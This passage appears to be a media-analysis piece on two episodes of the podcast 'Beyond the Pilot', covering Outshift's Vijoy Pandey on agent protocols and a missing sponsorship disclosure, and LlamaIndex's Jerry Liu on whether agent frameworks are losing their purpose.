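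#### The sponsor as a guest

The podcast's main sponsor is Outshift, the part of the network-equipment maker Cisco that develops new technologies. Vijoy Pandey, who runs Outshift, was the guest on 15 April 2026. He argued that current protocols let agents exchange messages but don't give them a shared understanding of what they are trying to do. One example was a medical appointment that involves separate agents for insurance, diagnostics and scheduling, each with its own goals and information. His criticism included A2A, a protocol Google had introduced a year earlier at the conference Witteveen reported on to the Singapore meetup.

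Outshift is building the layer that Pandey says is missing, so the sponsor used the episode to argue for its own work. VentureBeat's notes repeat Pandey's results as fact, including a rise in error detection from 10–15% to 100% in a system for configuring networks. They identify Pandey as the head of Outshift but leave out the "Presented by Outshift" line that appears under several other episodes. The line is also missing from two episodes with unrelated guests, so this may have been an oversight, and the hosts may have mentioned the sponsorship aloud. Still, listeners needed the disclosure most in this episode. Nothing suggests that Witteveen wrote the notes or arranged the sponsorship.

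#### Are frameworks losing their purpose?

Two weeks later, Witteveen and Marshall interviewed Jerry Liu, co-founder and chief executive of LlamaIndex. The company's framework is best known for retrieval, the technique Witteveen covered in his 2023 tutorials. When Liu started it, GPT-3 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so developers needed software to pick out the few passages a model should read.

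Liu argues that better models have removed much of that need. An agent can now search a set of files with simple tools, read what it finds and search again, which Liu says works better than an elaborate retrieval pipeline. Coding agents have also made it easy to write the connections that a framework used to supply. Companies such as Anthropic are building more of the surrounding software themselves, including the secure environments in which agents run.

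VentureBeat's notes claim that Liu declared frameworks like LlamaIndex "obsolete", but Liu's quoted statement is more limited. diyhaven858's *The AI scaffolding layer is collapsing*, a repost of VentureBeat's article about the episode, quotes Liu as saying there is "less of a need for frameworks" that help users put together fixed workflows in a shallow way. This doesn't rule out a need for frameworks that do something harder.

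Liu also has a product to sell: LlamaIndex has moved into software that extracts text and tables from documents, which Liu expects to stay valuable whichever model is ahead. But it is unusual for a founder to play down the product that made the company's name, and Liu has made the same case on another podcast, Chain of Thought.

Other guests on *Beyond the Pilot* give reasons to accept only part of Liu's argument. In March, LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, agreed that the choice of framework matters less than giving a model the right information at the right time. But LangChain has responded by building more software for agents, including a ready-made system that can plan, delegate tasks and store long results in files. Min Chen, chief AI officer of the legal publisher LexisNexis, said in February that ordinary retrieval can return a relevant court case that a later ruling has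 overturned, so LexisNexis adds a map of how points of law are connected. A smarter agent could check for later rulings itself, but it would still need reliable data about them.

The code in Witteveen's 2023 videos is probably much more outdated than the ideas. Developers still have to get the right passages to the model and find out when it has misread them, even if an agent now does the searching. Witteveen had made a video about LiteParse, LlamaIndex's document-reading tool, earlier that April, so he knew about the company's change of direction. VentureBeat attributes the case against frameworks to Liu alone and doesn't report whether Witteveen agrees with it.
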